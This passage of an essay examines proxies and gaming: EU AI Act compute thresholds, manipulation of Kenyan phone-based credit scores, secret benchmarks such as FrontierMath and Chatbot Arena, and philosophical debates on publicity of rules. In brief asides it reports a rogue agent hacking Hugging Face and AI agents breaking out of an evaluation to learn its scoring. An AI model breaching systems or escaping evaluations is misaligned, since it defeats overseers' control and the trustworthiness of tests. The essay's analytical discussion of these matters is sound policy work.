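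The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria. According to Prighter's copy of the text, *Annex XIII*, they include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The criteria resemble an index with many components, but they have no weights or formula, so two officials could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to designate it.

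The threshold is therefore much more predictable than the Commission's judgment. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before spending anything on training, but it cannot calculate how the Commission will weigh the model's autonomy against its number of users.

The threshold also creates less work for officials than designation, which requires them to build a case for each model. With the threshold, they need to examine a model's risks at this stage only if the provider contests the presumption. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had just 36 staff in July 2026. It is less clear which approach is easier for developers. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold has to contest the presumption to avoid extra duties, whereas a provider below it has none unless the Commission designates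 its model.

Compute is easier to check than most of the criteria in Annex XIII, at least for officials. Some of those criteria, such as the number of business users, are also simple counts, but there is no agreed unit for autonomy. Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

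Annex XIII tracks risk more closely than a count of training operations does, because it lets the Commission consider a model's tools when deciding whether to designate it. Stan reports that in July 2026 a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether an agent can do this depends partly on its tools, which the count leaves out.

It is hard to judge how well designation works in practice. The European Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, according to its *Article 52* page. Neither that page nor the Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers names a designated model. The scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission issued the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* at the end of July 2026.

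### Thresholds in California and New York

California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below the American ones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

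SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning towards a model's training total. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, but the revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork. The law has no procedure for designating individual models below 10²⁶ operations, so they stay outside it however capable they turn out to be, unless the legislature changes the definition.

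### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, and should not let it determine by itself what precautions a developer must take. Used this way, the proxy does less harm when it flags a safe model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are above the threshold and only five of those are dangerous. The other 15 would be evaluated unnecessarily. A dangerous model among the 980 below the threshold would get no such evaluation, so the filter's value depends mainly on how many dangerous models it misses.

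Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk. Erben and colleagues favour thresholds but describe several developments that support her doubts.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁴ four years later, so a model could have it without reaching the European threshold. Extra training on well-chosen data can also improve a model substantially with little compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K after extra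 training that used about 2% of its original compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Under Erben and colleagues' counting rule, the small model's total includes the computation the larger model uses to produce its answers, but not the far greater amount used to train the larger model. The small model can therefore gain abilities that its total does not reflect. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

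A model can also use more computation when it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, for example, reasons at length before replying. Letting a model reason for longer can improve its answers without increasing its training compute.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how far these developments had gone by January 2025. Its base model was DeepSeek-V3, and Erben and colleagues estimate that the later training to improve its reasoning used about 20% of the total compute. That puts the total at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold of 10²⁵, but DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1 on maths and coding tasks.

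This is a serious failure for a rule meant to find models that match the most advanced ones, but it does less damage to the idea that compute can help predict where new abilities will appear first. Erben and colleagues point out that companies have tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models instead of cutting their spending, so the most capable model is still likely to be among those trained with the most compute. The threshold therefore seems reasonable for predicting who will reach a dangerous ability first, but not who will have it two years later.

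A threshold also gives developers a reason to stay below it by reducing measured compute without giving up capability. Erben and colleagues consider compute fairly resistant to this because cutting it usually makes a model worse, but they accept that a threshold rewards techniques that use less compute. They suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This could expose false reports, and it might also draw attention to honestly reported models that the threshold missed.

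### Whether to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They feared that the 10²⁵ threshold would soon cover too many, though their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 models to about 2,000. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice had planned for only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, they accept that the threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but warn that it may soon stop working.

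A single increase in the threshold would not last long. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate it would catch up with a tenfold increase in about a year and a half. The Commission could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then rise automatically, but a leading company could influence it by choosing when to disclose a large run, and other developers would find it harder to plan.

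There is also a good argument for lowering the threshold. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models with the same 10²⁵ FLOP, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. Whether to raise or lower it depends on the objective. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and if the aim is to monitor that group, the threshold should rise with the group's compute. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer because a better model exists. If the aim is to track every model above a fixed level of danger, raising the threshold tenfold moves it in the wrong direction.

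Erben and colleagues answer that society may adapt to a given capability, for instance by using other AI systems for defence, and that the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. Adaptation is hard to count on. Designation is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it requires the same scarce experts as assessing models, and one of Erben and colleagues' main reasons for raising the threshold is that the authorities lack the capacity to assess many models.

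France and Germany pushed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In February 2026 it made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports. This order is awkward because a higher threshold would leave more models to be identified through those criteria.

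Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it within months. In July the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) but did not change the threshold. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission's text of Article 51 still gave 10²⁵ FLOP and marked no amendment.

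### Measuring a model's reach

Some harms depend less on how capable a model is than on how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, gives the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation. Each conversation might have little effect, but across millions of users the bias could shift public opinion, even if the chatbot is not near the technological frontier.

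Reach here means the number of people who interact directly with a model. It excludes people who only read an article the model wrote, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. For a model with its own website or app, the company would count the registered users who send it more than a set number of requests in a month. If people can use the model without an account, the company would count IP addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

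Counting users is harder when other companies build products on a model. Suppose the school district's tutor runs on a language model that the vendor rents from a larger company. The larger company sees one customer, but 50,000 pupils use the model through the tutor. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that both companies report their users each month and that officials add up the totals for each model. The total would include the vendor as well as the pupils, but one extra user in 50,000 makes little difference.

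Downloads, web searches and news coverage are poor substitutes for company reports of a model's use, because they measure popularity instead, and some are easy to inflate. Surveys would not work well either, because people often don't know which version of a model they are using. However, nobody outside the company can easily check the count it reports.

Röttger and colleagues expect that companies with thousands of users would have to report, and suggest treating reach as a reason for concern only when a model has millions of users. Under Annex XIII, a model is already presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That threshold is much lower, but the two figures are not directly comparable, since one business may have five employees or serve a million customers.

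Reach measures exposure rather than harm, so a model with a strong political bias gets the same score as an equally popular model without one. Officials would still have to test for the bias. Some of the duties that follow from classification, such as protecting the model from theft, would also do little to reduce bias, although a general duty to assess and reduce risks could cover it.

It is also doubtful whether reach alone could be enough to classify a model. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but unremarkable chatbot may lack. Röttger and colleagues propose reach as only one factor among several, so the Commission would have to decide how to weigh a million users against a modest amount of compute.

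## Keeping a measure secret to prevent gaming

A developer who knows that the European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP can plan a training run that stops just short of it. If the Commission kept the number secret, this would be much harder, but developers also couldn't tell whether the law applied to them.

The argument for secrecy is that anyone who knows how a score is calculated can look for the easiest way to raise it, which often improves nothing. In 2013, the magazine U.S. News ranked American law schools by a published formula that gave 25% weight to selectivity and 20% to graduates' employment. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance scores, and some created jobs for their graduates.

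Secrecy is an old way to prevent gaming. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of the syllabus an exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Most exams still have a public syllabus and secret questions.

### Hiding the weights

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyze when an employer benefits from hiding how much each part of a job counts. In their model, a worker does two tasks and finds one slightly easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer wants a reasonable balance between the tasks. If pay is a weighted sum of the results and the worker knows the weights, the worker tends to concentrate on whichever task pays better for the effort. The employer could offer a choice of such contracts, but no set of them would get both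 types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks.

Ederer and colleagues propose that the employer write two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and commit to choosing between them at random. The worker knows both formulas but not which one will apply.

Suppose the tutor's vendor has 10 hours to divide between drilling and explaining. A unit of progress takes 1 hour for drilling and 1.1 hours for explaining. If the district pays £1 for a unit of either, the vendor earns most by only drilling. Now suppose the district will pay £2 a unit for only one of the tasks, and won't reveal which until the work is done. Drilling alone would earn £20 or nothing, which is still £10 on average. Making 4.76 units of progress on each task would earn £9.52 for certain. A cautious vendor would probably choose the £9.52, so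 pupils would get both kinds of teaching.

If the district knew that explaining took this vendor 10% longer, it could pay 10% more for it and would not need secrecy. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is always better when the employer knows which task the worker prefers. The same is true when the worker is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or when the employer gains too little from balanced effort. In these cases the employer would be paying workers to accept a risk that achieves too little.

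Opacity is the better scheme when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other. It can also be better when luck has little effect on the measured results, or affects both tasks in the same way. The proofs cover extreme cases, but numerical examples suggest that opacity also becomes more attractive when workers are more cautious and when the employer cares more about balance between the tasks. The comparison leaves out more complicated pay formulas, which might do better than either scheme but would be hard to design and explain.

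The mechanism depends on a dislike of risk, so it may not carry over to AI training. Reinforcement learning generally teaches a model to raise its average score, and on average a coin toss between £2 and nothing is worth as much as a certain £1. A model trained this way would have the same reason to concentrate on drilling as before. Randomly dropping criteria from a rubric did seem to help somewhat in the language model experiments, but probably because it made individual tricks harder to learn.

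Even with people, an employer can hide too much. Manheim suggests that academics who don't know which metrics will decide their promotion will distort those metrics less, but he warns that secrecy raises problems of fairness and trust. He also points out that people can't work towards a goal nobody has specified, whereas the worker in the two-task model knows what the two tasks are.

### A phone app in Kenya

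Lenders in Kenya often decide how much to lend based on how people use their phones. An app records calls, texts and other activity, and a model converts the record into a credit score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) report in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* that borrowers have learned which habits raise their borrowing limits, and that several lenders restricted lending after such manipulation.

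In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the same researchers (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested whether a lender could safely publish its scoring rule. They built a similar app and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to its guess about their income, intelligence or some other characteristic. The researchers already knew these characteristics, mostly from a survey and tests.

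Participants first used their phones as usual for a week. In later weeks many of them received random offers to change one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. Their responses allowed the researchers to estimate how costly each behaviour was to change. Suppose someone naturally sends *x* texts a week, and changing this to *x*\* costs them ½*c*(*x*\* − *x*)² in money and trouble. If the app pays *β* for each text, they will keep adding texts until one more costs as much as it earns, which gives

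*x*\* = *x* + *β*/*c*.

A small *c* means the behaviour is easy to manipulate. The 2025 revision of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, puts *c* at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, with payments measured in cents. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, so payments based on a standard model rose by 0.625 cents for each call and fell by 0.395 cents for each text. A typical person who knew this would make about one more call and send 11 fewer texts each week, without becoming any richer.

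Complex behaviours were generally harder to manipulate than simple ones. An online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), gives an estimated cost of 0.03 for the number of texts sent and 28 for how much that number varied between weekdays. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one extra text is a much smaller change than one extra unit of variation. But people plausibly find it easier to send more texts than to control a statistic about them, which is one reason to use a complicated index.

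### A rule that allows for manipulation

Some people are better at gaming than others, so the app's score begins to measure gaming ability as well as income. In the experiment, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the app could subtract that amount and predict as well as before.

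The researchers' estimator chooses weights that will predict well after people have reacted to them. A simplified case shows how it works. Suppose the behaviour *x* is a perfect measure of the objective and has a variance of 1. The rule gives it a weight of *β*, and each person responds by changing it by *βg*, where *g* is their ease of gaming and is unrelated to *x*. Once the rule has corrected for the average change, its expected squared error is

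(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴ Var(*g*).

The first term is the error from giving a useful signal too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. A standard model, fitted only to past behaviour, sets *β* to 1. If Var(*g*) is also 1, the error is 1, which is no better than ignoring the behaviour. The best weight is about 0.59, which cuts the error to 0.29. With several behaviours, the estimator also shifts weight towards those that are harder to change. For income, it cut the deduction for each text from 0.395 to 0.107 cents but reduced the payment for each call only slightly.

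### What disclosure cost

In the last stage of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings a week if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. It randomly determined whether to show them the formula used for the guess. Those who saw the formula also got a calculator showing how much different numbers of calls and texts would earn. Nobody who had seen a formula was later offered money for the same characteristic with the formula hidden.

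People who did not see the formula were bad at guessing it. When the app rewarded them for seeming rich, they sent more texts and made fewer calls on average, the opposite of what high earners did, though these changes could have been due to chance. People who saw the formula mostly changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded.

The table gives the 2025 results for all characteristics together. The error is roughly the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it would have paid with accurate information.

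| Scoring rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Allows for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. If a lender switched to the new estimator when disclosing the rule, error would rise by only 9%. The corresponding figures were 23% and about 8% in the 2020 version of the study, which covered fewer characteristics, and 17% and 6% in the 2023 draft. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the new estimator did better under disclosure in every version.

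Both percentages use the secret standard rule as the baseline. A lender already using the new rule in secret would still see its error rise by 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13, if it disclosed the rule.

The experiment may also overstate how much the new estimator would help in other settings. According to the 2026 appendix, the researchers chose characteristics partly because the two methods gave noticeably different rules, which probably favoured characteristics that were easy to game. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance. The app also predicted income poorly to begin with, since the phone data explained less than 3% of the variation. A lender with much better data might lose more from gaming, because its predictions would start out more accurate.

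A company can use the method to estimate how much disclosure would hurt performance without disclosing anything. It needs to know only how people behave naturally and how hard each behaviour is to change. For the new rules, Björkegren and colleagues predicted a performance loss of 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they observed. For the standard rules, however, they predicted that the error would more than double. A company that relied on the estimate for standard rules could greatly overestimate its need for secrecy.

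Many companies keep their rule secret and retrain it often. They wait for people to discover the rule, then fit a new one to the changed behaviour. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, this approach came close to the new estimator's accuracy after about four rounds and then got worse. A lender would also have to make some bad loans in each round to learn what had changed.

### When secrecy makes decisions worse

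Strategic classification is the problem of classifying people who may change their data in response to the classification rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people don't know the rule and have to infer it from examples. It identifies conditions under which secrecy increases the classification error, and calls this increase the "price of opacity".

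Suppose a lender wants to lend to people whose natural score is at least 60. It knows that anyone will raise their score by up to 10 points to get a loan, so it sets the cut-off at 70. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone with a natural score between 60 and 70 raises their score to 70, nobody below 60 tries, and the lender makes the correct decision about every applicant.

If the lender keeps the cut-off secret, applicants might guess from their friends' experience that it is 65. Someone with a score of 62 raises it to 65, and the lender turns them down. Someone with 67 does nothing, thinking they are safe, and is turned down too. The lender now rejects every good applicant between 60 and 70. If applicants guess 75 instead, those between 60 and 65 think they can't reach the cut-off and don't try.

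The lender in this example chose its cut-off expecting applicants to know it. A lender that could keep a cut-off of 60 completely secret might avoid both gaming and these mistakes. But borrowers talk to each other, so applicants who know previous borrowers would have an advantage over equally good applicants who don't.

The Kenyan results don't show this kind of harm. When the rules were secret, the one designed to account for manipulation did slightly better than the standard one, though the difference could have been chance. This may be because payments rose smoothly with behaviour, so a wrong guess changed someone's payment a little instead of losing them a whole loan. Secrecy is probably more harmful when a small misunderstanding can turn an approval into a rejection.

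### Gaming and real improvement

Disclosure can also lead people to do something useful. A student who learns what an exam covers may study it, which raises both their score and their knowledge. Björkegren and colleagues assume in their model that every response to the rule is manipulation. That assumption is reasonable for texting habits but would be a mistake for most exams.

In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) allow for people who really improve as well as game the measure, and find that transparency can even make predictions more accurate. For example, an employer might judge applicants by a qualification that makes them better at the job and by a hobby that good workers merely happen to share. If the employer publishes its rule, everyone claims the hobby, so it no longer helps identify good workers and the employer has to rely more on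 the qualification. If capable people find the qualification easier to earn, more of them will earn it, which makes them better workers and lets the employer identify them more accurately.

This result is theoretical and depends on how much easier it is for capable people to improve than for others. Applicants may also be worse off, since they have to pay for the qualification and still take the trouble to claim the hobby. But given this result, a company that defends secrecy by pointing out that people would respond to its rule should also have to explain why their response would be useless.

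The school district could ask this about each signal in its index. If it announces that pupils will have to choose a method for an unfamiliar problem, the vendor's easiest way to raise the score may be to teach them how. If it announces that retrying after an error counts, the vendor may just make the "try again" button bigger. The district could therefore publish what pupils need to be able to do and keep secret which log signals it uses as clues. In the Kenyan data, one of the most predictive signals was the average level of a phone's battery, which people can easily change without becoming richer. An index mostly made of such signals is a poor basis for a reward even while it is secret, because it will fail as soon as someone works out what they are.

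### Hidden tests for AI models

If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they may end up in a language model's training data even if nobody intends it, as some of GSM8K's seem to have. Accounting for manipulation, as in Kenya, would be much harder with benchmarks, because a memorised answer may look exactly like one the model worked out.

The obvious way to prevent gaming of a benchmark is to keep its questions secret. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems that it launched in 2024, publishing a few examples and keeping the rest private. However, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and Epoch did not disclose this at the launch. Epoch later said that it should have been more open, that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some solutions from OpenAI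 as a check. There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not confirm that it hadn't.

If one developer obtains a private test, it gains an advantage that nobody else can see, whereas a public test gives every developer the same opportunity to cheat. Keeping questions from the developer is also difficult, because if a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes, which matters because Epoch judged three of the eight benchmarks it reviewed to be flawed.

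Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The leaderboard's operators replied that any company could submit more models and that it was not unfair for one to submit more than another. Fresh votes on the released version would remove the part of its lead that was due to luck, but not the part that came from what the company had learned about voters' tastes by testing so many versions.

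Access to data was unequal too. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received less than a third between them. When they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is strong evidence that the data helps a model do well on this kind of test, but not that it makes the model more useful in general.

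Much of this secrecy did nothing to protect the test. The operators could have published the score of every version a company tried without revealing any future questions, and readers could then have taken the number of attempts into account. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard stop companies from withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private testing.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply the same thinking to AI. They accept that hiding a well-designed system can make an attack harder, but they think it is dangerous to rely on secrecy as the main defence, because it can create false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding flaws that an attacker may find anyway. Security researchers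 often report a flaw privately, then publish it once the developer has had time to fix it.

An evaluator can keep a test's current questions private until it replaces them, while publishing how it writes and marks them, who has seen them, and every result. The questions are like a cipher's key, which must be secret but can be replaced if someone steals it. The evaluator can also let independent experts inspect the questions, but whether this is enough for the people a measure governs is a moral and sometimes legal question.

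Measures may become harder to keep secret as models become more capable. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken out of an evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how it was scored. Evaluators should therefore plan for questions to leak and have new ones ready. The school district could write its weekly algebra test itself, keep the questions from the vendor until pupils have taken the test, and then publish them so that teachers and parents can check the marking.

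## Whether a legitimate proxy must be public

Few parents would object if their school district kept the weekly algebra test secret until pupils had taken it, but many would object if a vendor scored their children with a 40-signal index and never explained it. Both measures are secret while the pupils are working, so secrecy alone can't be what makes the index worse.

People who want a measure to be public may want different things, and a measure can meet one of these demands and fail another. They may want it to be avowable, meaning that its user could say openly what they are doing and why. They may want disclosure, meaning that the user does say so. Or they may want to check compliance, meaning whether the user applied the measure correctly.

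| Measure | Could the district defend it openly? | Does the district disclose it? | Can parents check a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly test, published afterwards | Yes | After the test | Yes |
| 40-signal index with published code | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| 40-signal index that only auditors see | Probably | Only to auditors | No |
| Index secretly weighted to win renewals | No | No | No |

### Kant and Sidgwick on secrecy

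Immanuel Kant proposed a test of avowability in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose territory cuts it in two. If the large state announced that it absorbed such neighbours, small states would unite against it. It therefore has to hide its maxim, and Kant took this as a sign that the maxim is unjust.

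The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant's publicity test can show that a maxim is wrong but not that it is right. Kant noted that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide their plans. A vendor with a monopoly on school software, for example, could announce an unfair index and lose no customers. The test is also hypothetical. It concerns whether a rational public could know the maxim, not whether anyone has published it, so it leaves room for actual secrecy.

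Henry Sidgwick came close to the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He was a utilitarian, who judged actions by how much happiness they produce overall, and he thought some actions do good only while they remain rare. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, he argued, but telling people they may be celibate does no harm, because most of them want to marry anyway. Telling people they may lie when it is useful, however, would gradually weaken the feeling that keeps them honest. It could therefore be right to tell a useful lie but wrong to say in public that such lies are right.

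Sidgwick went further and concluded that people who hold this opinion should keep it fairly secret. In a passage reproduced in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006), he admitted that these conclusions were paradoxical and that ordinary moral opinion broadly rejects a hidden morality that differs from the one people are taught.

Neither philosopher wrote about measurement, but their arguments are easy to extend to it. Suppose the district tells pupils that only the weekly test counts, so that they will work at algebra, but secretly uses the index to place them in classes. If the index is more accurate and nobody finds out, the pupils may be better off, and a follower of Sidgwick might approve. The policy fails Kant's test, however, because announcing it would defeat it.

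The legal philosopher David Luban has a good reply to Sidgwick. Officials have to show that they know better than the public, not just that the public is often ignorant or wrong. Whether they do depends on how they got their positions. In the district's case, the people keeping the secret would include a vendor with money at stake.

Brad Hooker defends a publicity requirement in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He thinks moral rules must be suitable for people to acknowledge openly, teach to children and use to justify themselves to one another. Without this requirement, a utilitarian may have to accept that people should blame or even punish someone for doing the right thing, if this has good effects. Hooker was replying to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend Sidgwick but accept that there are usually strong reasons to avoid a secret morality.

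This disagreement probably matters little for a measure that governs thousands of pupils for years. Many employees would have to know the secret, and if one of them revealed it, pupils would have reason to doubt whatever else the district told them. Sidgwick's argument is much stronger for a single act that nobody will ever discover.

### A surprise police raid and a hidden test

Suppose the police plan to raid a local mafia on Tuesday. They can't announce the plan, because the suspects would hide. A maxim that includes the date therefore fails Kant's publicity test, even though the raid isn't unjust. The natural answer is that the police can defend a general policy of searching suspected criminals without warning. Suspects who know the policy still don't know when to hide, so the police can make the policy public and keep only the date secret.

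Kant's test is hard to apply because he didn't say how general a maxim should be. The test forbids harmless secrets if the maxim has to include every detail, but almost nothing if the maxim can be very general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines courts whose real goal is to keep the peace, but which let people believe the goal is justice so that they accept the courts' decisions more readily. This policy would fail if the courts announced it. But they could announce a vaguer policy of sometimes disguising one legitimate goal as another, and that might still work.

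Luban suggests limiting this problem by asking why publicity would defeat the plan. Its defeat is a sign of injustice only if people would resist at least partly for morally good reasons. Small states have a good reason to unite against a larger state that wants to absorb them, while the mafia has no comparable reason to escape a raid. This makes Kant's test more plausible but less independent, since anyone applying it already needs some idea of which reasons are good.

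*People's right to know and state secrecy* describes a more practical standard from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The public can then know and debate what kinds of things officials keep secret and why, even if it doesn't know the secrets themselves. For example, American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because either answer would reveal what they are protecting. Citizens can still debate the rule that allows the refusal, whereas Sidgwick would have kept the rule secret too.

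The same argument can be extended to justify hidden AI tests, although neither Kant nor Thompson considered them. An evaluator can announce that it keeps its current questions private so that developers can't train on them, and the announcement doesn't spoil the test. A developer that objects because it wanted to train on the questions has no legitimate complaint.

The comparison supports hiding the questions but not the standard. The suspects know that extortion is a crime, even though they don't know the date of the raid. A developer should similarly know what ability a test measures and what result would count as a failure. Otherwise, the test is more like a secret law than a surprise raid. A raid also stops being secret when it happens, and a court can then examine what the police did. An evaluator can allow similar scrutiny by publishing old questions when it replaces them.

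Epoch AI could easily defend keeping the problems in its maths benchmark, FrontierMath, private, but its silence at the launch about OpenAI's access to most of them is much harder to defend. If Epoch had announced a policy of giving one developer the problems without telling anyone else, other developers would have had good reason to distrust the results, even if OpenAI never misused its access.

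The random pay scheme that Ederer and colleagues analysed does better, because it works only if the worker knows that the employer will choose between two formulas. Kant thought that maxims which need publicity to succeed are consistent with both politics and right, which seems too generous because a tyrant's threats also work only if people hear them. Still, a district that announces a random choice does not deceive anyone about how it will pay the vendor.

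### Public rules and the argument over high pay

A measure can be openly acknowledged even if no one can check it. In his idea of public rules, John Rawls required more than this of principles of justice. The rules must still work when everyone knows them and knows that others know them. They must be clear enough for people to tell what they have to do, using information they can get. People must also be able to find out whether others are complying.

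The requirement that people be able to check compliance probably applies to society as a whole rather than to each person. For example, anyone can see whether a park is full of litter, even if they can't tell who dropped it. Rawls used the idea of public rules to argue that justice should concern primary goods, such as income and liberties, rather than welfare. Nobody can measure welfare accurately, so citizens could not sensibly apply a principle for distributing it.

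An argument about high pay made it important to decide how strict the requirement should be. Rawls's difference principle seems to allow a surgeon a high salary if paying her less would leave the worst off with worse care. G. A. Cohen objected that a surgeon who really accepted the principle would not demand the high salary. He thought a just society needs an egalitarian ethos, a shared sense of duty that leads people to consider the worst off when they choose their work. This ethos still lets people give some priority to their own interests and makes allowance for unusually burdensome jobs.

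Andrew Williams replied in 1998 that people could not tell whether anyone was following this ethos. Suppose the surgeon earns £150,000 but would have done the same work for £80,000. The tax office can see what she earns but not what she would have accepted. To judge whether she follows the ethos, other people would need to know which other jobs she could do, how much each would help the worst off, how burdensome she finds surgery and how much self-interest the ethos allows. She may not know all of this herself. Williams concluded that we have reason to reject principles of justice that demand so much information.

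He gave three reasons why people need public rules. If they don't know what justice demands, they can't freely accept those demands as their own. Without that knowledge, they also miss the good of knowingly maintaining a fair society together, much as musicians who can't hear one another miss part of the good of playing in an orchestra. And people are more likely to support institutions that they can see are just, which helps those institutions last.

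Cohen replies in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) by distinguishing justice from the rules a society adopts to regulate itself. A tax law has to be clear and enforceable, so publicity is a good reason to prefer one tax law to another. But an inequality that nobody can check may still be unjust. During the Second World War, people in Britain thought that everyone had a duty to "do his bit". Nobody could have stated exactly how much sacrifice this required, and some people could not tell whether they were doing enough, but it would be absurd to conclude that they had no such duty.

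Cohen also discusses a husband who says he can't wash up because his back hurts. To judge whether he is being fair, someone would have to know how bad the pain is and compare all the other work he and his wife do. Paula Casal uses cases like this to argue that Williams's objection proves too much, because it would also rule out a very plausible duty to share housework fairly. She writes that justice here requires "good-faith efforts, not omniscience".

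Cohen seems right that an injustice doesn't disappear when nobody can detect it. But defenders of public rules can point out that washing up is little trouble for the husband, and that the benefit of winning the war was enormous. Vagueness is more worrying when a duty is burdensome compared with the good it does. Conscientious people may give up far more than they owe, and they have a reasonable interest in knowing that others are doing their share.

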